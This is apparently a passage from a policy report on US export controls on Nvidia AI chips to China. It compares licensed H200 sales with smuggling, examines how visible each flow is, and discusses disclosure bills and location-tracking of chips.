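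The rule contains three important limits:

- BIS will review applications case by case, so it may still approve large rentals.
- Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are exempt. This matters a great deal to ByteDance, whose apps depend on them. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a rented chip is ranking videos or training a language model.
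- The restriction applies to exports and to transfers abroad. A data center in the United States that buys its chips at home makes no export, so renting those chips to a Chinese customer appears to remain legal.

A separate provision aimed at smuggling requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The article also reports that the rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a controversy over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text, which is unusual for a BIS rule.

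China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). By early December the rule had been in force for only about two weeks, so there was no evidence yet of how much renting it would stop. The rule could send some customers back to the smugglers, but it can't explain the high street prices, because a Blackwell server already cost more than 20 million yuan in October.

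### Whether licensed sales reduce smuggling or hide it

The argument that licensed sales reduce smuggling is based on price. A licensed H200 costs about $27,000, while the October quote for a server works out at more than $110,000 per chip. A company that can get enough licensed chips has no reason to pay four times as much for smuggled ones, which also come without support from Nvidia.

The summer of 2025 offers some evidence for this. Smugglers sold about $1 billion of Nvidia chips in China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. The tighter controls were probably not the only cause of the boom, because the B200 was also becoming available in those months, and Epoch AI assumes that it made up more than half of the smuggled chips. Epoch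 AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall at first when the United States reopened H20 sales in July, but could not tell whether demand recovered after China blocked the H20.

The 2024 figures suggest that legal sales have a limited effect on smuggling when the legal chip is weak. Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s to China that year without needing a license, equal to 150,000 H100s. Chinese companies still paid smugglers for faster chips, and Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling that year is 159,000. The H200 should replace more smuggled chips than the H20 did, because it is as fast as an H100, but it is a poor substitute for a B300.

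The opposing argument is that legal chips make illegal ones harder to identify. Before 2026, an H200 in a mainland data center was strong evidence that someone had broken US export law. Now the chip's owner can say it came from a licensed batch, and an investigator would have to check its serial number against Nvidia's records to disprove this. The customer checks in the January licensing rule do not solve this problem, since they apply only to buyers who asked for a license.

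This is a reasonable concern, but no smuggler is publicly known to have used licensed sales in this way. Licensed sales would also provide no cover for Blackwell chips such as the B200, because the United States has licensed none for China. If half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, they accounted for about 70 percent of the smuggled computing power.

Some of the H200s that reportedly reached the mainland through intermediaries could be chips that Washington had licensed but Beijing had not allowed in. Those chips would be contraband in China even if their sale had complied with American rules.

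The H200 deliveries of 2026 were too small to show whether licensed sales replace smuggled chips, since perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 chips had reached the mainland by November. They did not end the shortage, as the price of an H200 server tripled in a year. But the price of Blackwell servers, which had no licensed competition, rose about fivefold in roughly ten months. Licensed chips may have held the H200's price down a little, or buyers may simply have wanted the newer chips more. A better test would come if Beijing admitted several hundred thousand H200s at once. If licensed sales replace smuggled chips, the street price of the H200 should then fall sharply, and by more than the price of Blackwell servers.

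## How visible licensed and covert influxes are

Outsiders can count the licensed H200s that Nvidia delivered more precisely than they can count smuggled chips, and several months sooner. But public evidence on how many licensed H200s entered mainland China is about as imprecise as the best estimate of smuggling, and nobody has published a figure for how many of them are running.

### What outsiders know about each flow

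The table lists the best public evidence for each flow. The last column divides the highest plausible figure by the lowest, so an exact count would give 1. The table leaves out counts with no usable public figure, such as the licensed H20 volume.

| Flow | Count | Source | Delay | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20, January to April 2025 | Ordered | Unnamed sources, consistent with Nvidia's accounts | Up to 3 months | 1.4 |
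| H20, January to April 2025 | Shipped | Nvidia's results | 50–121 days | 1.3 |
| H20 under the August 2025 licenses | Shipped | Nvidia's results | 24–83 days | 1.3 |
| H200, 2026 | Licensed | Unnamed sources | About 3 months | 1.6 |
| H200, quarter to October 25, 2026 | Shipped | Nvidia's results | 23–113 days | 1.6 |
| H200, 2026 | Landed | Unnamed sources | Weeks | 6 |
| H200, 2026 | Installed | None | – | Unknown |
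| RTX Pro 5500 | Ordered | Unnamed sources and one buyer's filing | Weeks or more | Unknown, because buyers inflate orders |
| Smuggled chips, through 2025 | Total brought into China | Epoch AI's estimate | 7–14 months for prosecuted cases | 5.4 |
| Chips rented abroad | None | Reports on single projects | – | Unknown |

Nearly all the uncertainty about how many licensed chips shipped comes from their price. Nvidia reported its licensed sales for the autumn quarter to the nearest $0.1 billion, which is accurate to about 2 percent, and it could remove most of the remaining doubt by publishing the number of chips. No company or agency could do the same for smuggled chips, because nobody has a complete list of them.

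Epoch AI's range is a 90 percent interval from a simulation and measures computing power, while the range for shipped H200s comes from a set of assumed prices. But changing the method would hardly close the gap between 1.6 and 5.4.

Counts of shipped chips also depend on Nvidia's accounts being right. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) mentions an accounting investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission. If Nvidia had recorded revenue in the wrong quarter, the H200 count for that quarter would be wrong, whatever price an analyst assumed.

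### How late each count arrives

Nvidia publishes its sales once a quarter, so the delay between a shipment and its disclosure depends on when in the quarter the chip ships. A chip shipped on July 27, 2026, the first day of the quarter, appeared in the results 113 days later, on November 17. One shipped on the last day, October 25, appeared after 23 days. If Nvidia shipped at an even pace, the average delay was 68 days.

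A one-day difference in shipping date can greatly change how soon Nvidia reports a sale. A chip shipped on July 26 fell in the previous quarter, and Nvidia published that quarter's results 31 days later. But the company then disclosed only that H200 sales to China were below 1 percent of data center revenue, which is much vaguer than the later figure.

Any H200s that Nvidia shipped between October 26 and the halt will take longer to appear in its quarterly results. According to secwatch.observer, the current quarter has an extra week and ends on January 31, 2027. If Nvidia again takes 23 days to publish, a chip shipped on October 26 will appear in the results 120 days later.

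Smuggling prosecutions became public 7 to 14 months after the shipments, three to six times the average delay for licensed chips. Each prosecution also reveals only one scheme, while a quarterly result can cover all of Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. In early December 2026, outsiders knew the value of licensed sales through October 25 but had no estimate of smuggling for any part of the year.

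Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Guilty pleas had already established that smuggling happens, so his statement does little to show how many chips were smuggled.

### Where Nvidia's accounts stop helping

Nvidia's revenue implies that it had sold at most about 122,000 licensed H200s, at $27,000 each. The number that reached the mainland could hardly be higher, unless Chinese customs admitted some chips that Nvidia still owned. The minimum, 20,000, comes from two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. The highest figure is about six times the lowest, a slightly wider range than for smuggled chips.

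The narrower estimate of 30,000 to 50,000 also rests on unnamed sources. Individual covert shipments are better documented publicly than licensed ones. An indictment lists dates and values that prosecutors must be ready to defend in court, while no official has said publicly how many licensed H200s crossed the border.

Smuggling is still the much larger unknown in absolute terms. The low and high figures differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents for smuggling and about 100,000 chips for licensed H200s on the mainland. The uncertainty about smuggling therefore matters more for estimating China's total computing power, but the uncertainty about licensed H200s matters more for judging whether the H200 policy is working, because 100,000 chips is most of what Nvidia sold under that policy.

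### Model releases as evidence of licensed chips

A developer's technical report could show which chips are in use. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about training, counts hardware as disclosed only if the developer gives both the type of chip and the number. Another item on its list is the total of chip-hours, which analysts can also turn into a count:

average number of chips running = chip-hours ÷ hours of training

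A hypothetical report of 20 million H200-hours over 90 days would imply about 9,300 chips. Because the study accepts chip-hours rounded to one significant figure, the true number could be from about 6,900 to 11,600. Even so, the public would know more than it does now about any H200s installed in China.

No Chinese model release or technical report appears to have identified its chips as licensed H20s or H200s. Some name the chips but don't explain how the developer got them. The clearest example is *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model that operates computers. The team, from JD.com and universities in Hong Kong and mainland China, trained it on 16 servers with eight H200s each.

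JD.com is one of the reported licensed buyers, and the paper came out in November, about three months after the first reported deliveries, so the 128 chips could have come from a licensed batch. The team could also have used smuggled chips or rented chips abroad, since 128 H200s are well below the threshold of 758 in the November rule on remote access. Even if the chips were licensed, they would make up only about 1 percent of a batch of 10,000.

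A second H200 user is Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore. It reported in *How to Train a Real-World Silicon Concierge?* (2026) that it runs a customer service model on these chips. The company operates worldwide, so the servers may be outside China.

H20s are more likely to appear in papers about running models than in papers about training them. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a case study on 16 H20s, explains why by dividing each chip's arithmetic speed by its memory bandwidth:

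- H20: 296 ÷ 4.0 = 74 operations per byte
- H100: about 590 operations per byte

The H20's slow arithmetic hardly matters for generating text, which usually needs fewer than 74 operations for each byte read from memory. Processing a user's prompt and most training need far more operations per byte.

An H20 reported in a Chinese paper is also very unlikely to have been sold under a license. Nvidia shipped about 1.4 million H20s before the April 2025 ban, when they needed no license, and about 5,000 under the August licenses. If a laboratory's chips were a random draw from that total, fewer than 4 in 1,000 would be licensed.

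DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, has become less specific about the chips it uses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recounts that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, because export controls prevented it from buying H100s. The infrastructure chapter of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company tested a method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but gives neither the Nvidia model nor the number of chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of the V4 models, does name Huawei's Ascend hardware in its title.

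Chinese developers have good reasons for this pattern. Beijing wants them to use domestic chips, so they get good publicity from naming Huawei but can face questions from officials in both countries if they name Nvidia. Even a developer whose H200s were licensed, and so legal under American law, might not want to draw attention to an import that Beijing had allowed reluctantly.

Silence is therefore weak evidence that a developer has no licensed chips. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company has them, and that a company with licensed chips would say so 10 percent of the time. If the company's next report doesn't mention any, the analyst should lower the estimate only to 47 percent. Early silence is even weaker evidence, because ByteDance and Tencent received their first batches in the summer of 2026 and a developer can take many months to train, test and release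 a large model. Silence in late 2027 would be stronger evidence, especially if developers that used to name their Nvidia chips had stopped.

### Whether legal chips are easier to track inside China

A licensed chip may be no easier to follow than a smuggled one after it reaches a Chinese data center. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls assume authorities can verify how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, but provide no means of doing so. The January licensing rule, for example, requires no report after delivery.

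The critic is right about where the chips go and who uses them, but the count of chips entering China is a separate matter. If ByteDance passed 1,000 licensed H200s to another Chinese company, BIS might never find out, yet the number of chips in the country would stay the same.

Licensed sales also give investigators something to check. Suppose a company has bought 10,000 H200s under license and secretly passed on 500 of them. An inspector with Nvidia's list of serial numbers picks 60 at random and asks to see those chips. The chance that at least one is missing is

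1 − 0.95^60 = 0.95

or 95 percent, so an inspector could detect the diversion by checking fewer than 1 percent of the chips. No such test works for smuggled chips, because nobody has a list from which to draw the sample.

BIS would need Beijing's cooperation to inspect a site in China, and the buyer might get enough notice to borrow back any missing chips. An inspector who found every chip in place would still not know who was using them remotely. The advantage of legal sales after delivery is therefore mostly potential, and the United States has not yet made much visible use of it.

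### Publishing license and shipment totals

The easiest improvement would be for BIS to publish totals for each type of chip. It already knows the quantity on every license, so it would mostly just have to add them up.

A license total alone would have misled people in 2026, because Nvidia had delivered only 9 to 16 percent of the reported allowance by October 25. The number of chips shipped under those licenses would be far more useful. BIS evidently tracks that number, since its head, Jeffrey Kessler, described the shipments to Congress in July. If the agency published a monthly figure 30 days after the end of each month, outsiders would learn of a shipment within 30 to 60 days, without having to guess the price.

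The Export Control Reform Act keeps license applications confidential unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Publishing the total number of chips sold to ten buyers would protect each buyer's figure fairly well. But if only Nvidia sells H200s to China, anyone could divide its licensed revenue by that total to learn its average price. Publishing the total a quarter late would reduce the harm to Nvidia but not remove it.

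None of the export bills now before Congress would require BIS to publish such totals, judging by their description in Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

### Reports to Congress

An August 2025 law, the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, already requires annual reports to Congress on export license applications. But the reports cover only companies on certain US blacklists, which probably excludes most licensed H200 buyers.

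The AI Overwatch Act would go further by banning sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and giving Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, Faisal reports. Congress would have to learn of each license in time to block it, so its members would know the licensed volume almost as soon as BIS did. The public would still depend on hearings and leaks. Exporters would wait up to 30 days longer for each license, a short delay compared with the five months between the first H200 licenses and the first deliveries.

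This is one of three export control bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defense bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the three bills. Both chambers still have to pass the combined text, and the president has to sign it, before the bills become law.

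In 2025 Nvidia, with support from the White House, successfully lobbied to have a similar bill, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's defense package. In November 2026 Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued for a defense bill that would not harm the AI chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

Hearings may produce figures sooner than any new law. The Banking Committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he fails to appear on December 17, according to Mollman and Feldman. Senators could ask him how many H200s BIS has licensed and how many have shipped. Scott also said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records, according to the transcript published by Hendrix (2026). Those records could reveal much more about shipments to companies such as Megaspeed, though probably not quickly.

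### Chips that can confirm their location

Faisal reports that the Chip Security Act, also in the defense package, would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, through either location checks or inventory monitoring. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows tracking through company reports of where the chips are, site inspections, or signals from the chips that reveal their location.

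Company reports would be the cheapest and the weakest, since a company that hides chips can also sign a false statement. Inspections give better evidence, but only where inspectors can get in. Signals from the chips would cover many more sites, and one way to use them relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

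maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 kilometers per millisecond

If a chip replies to a server within 2 milliseconds, it is within 200 kilometers of that server. A chip that is supposed to be in Singapore but is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. A slow reply gives investigators a reason to look, but it doesn't prove that the chip has moved, because network congestion can also delay replies.

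This method would help detect smuggling through Southeast Asia much more than it would help track licensed H200s. Hong Kong and Shenzhen are about 30 kilometers apart, which adds 0.3 milliseconds to a round trip, and ordinary network delays can easily hide that. A timing check could therefore miss chips moving from Hong Kong to the mainland, the step outsiders know least about. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants tags on chips "so we can tell what country it goes to", but US export controls treat Hong Kong and Shenzhen as the same country, so identifying the country would not reveal a move between them.

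The signals would also come only from chips that are switched on and connected, so they would measure installed volume. An H200 in a warehouse would send no signal, and neither would a smuggled chip in a data center cut off from the internet. But a list of chips that had never sent a signal, or had stopped sending them, would help guide inspectors.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. He admits they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

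Nvidia's own software makes the claim of infeasibility harder to defend. Faisal reports that the software, Fleet Intelligence, can track processors for US government audits, and that Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require customers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use it. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang described it as a tool to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but insisted that no company could stop smuggling alone. The association's doubts are more reasonable for uncooperative owners, who could try to remove the software or feed it false data.

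All three methods would cost money for equipment and staff, but for licensed sales Beijing's reaction could be a bigger problem. When the Chinese cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited American proposals for tracking chips. A legal tracking requirement would give Beijing a stronger reason to refuse licensed chips, and a refusal would bring smugglers more customers. Congress could limit that risk by requiring signals only from chips sold to countries where diversion is common, such as Malaysia and Singapore, and relying on shipment totals for licensed sales to China.
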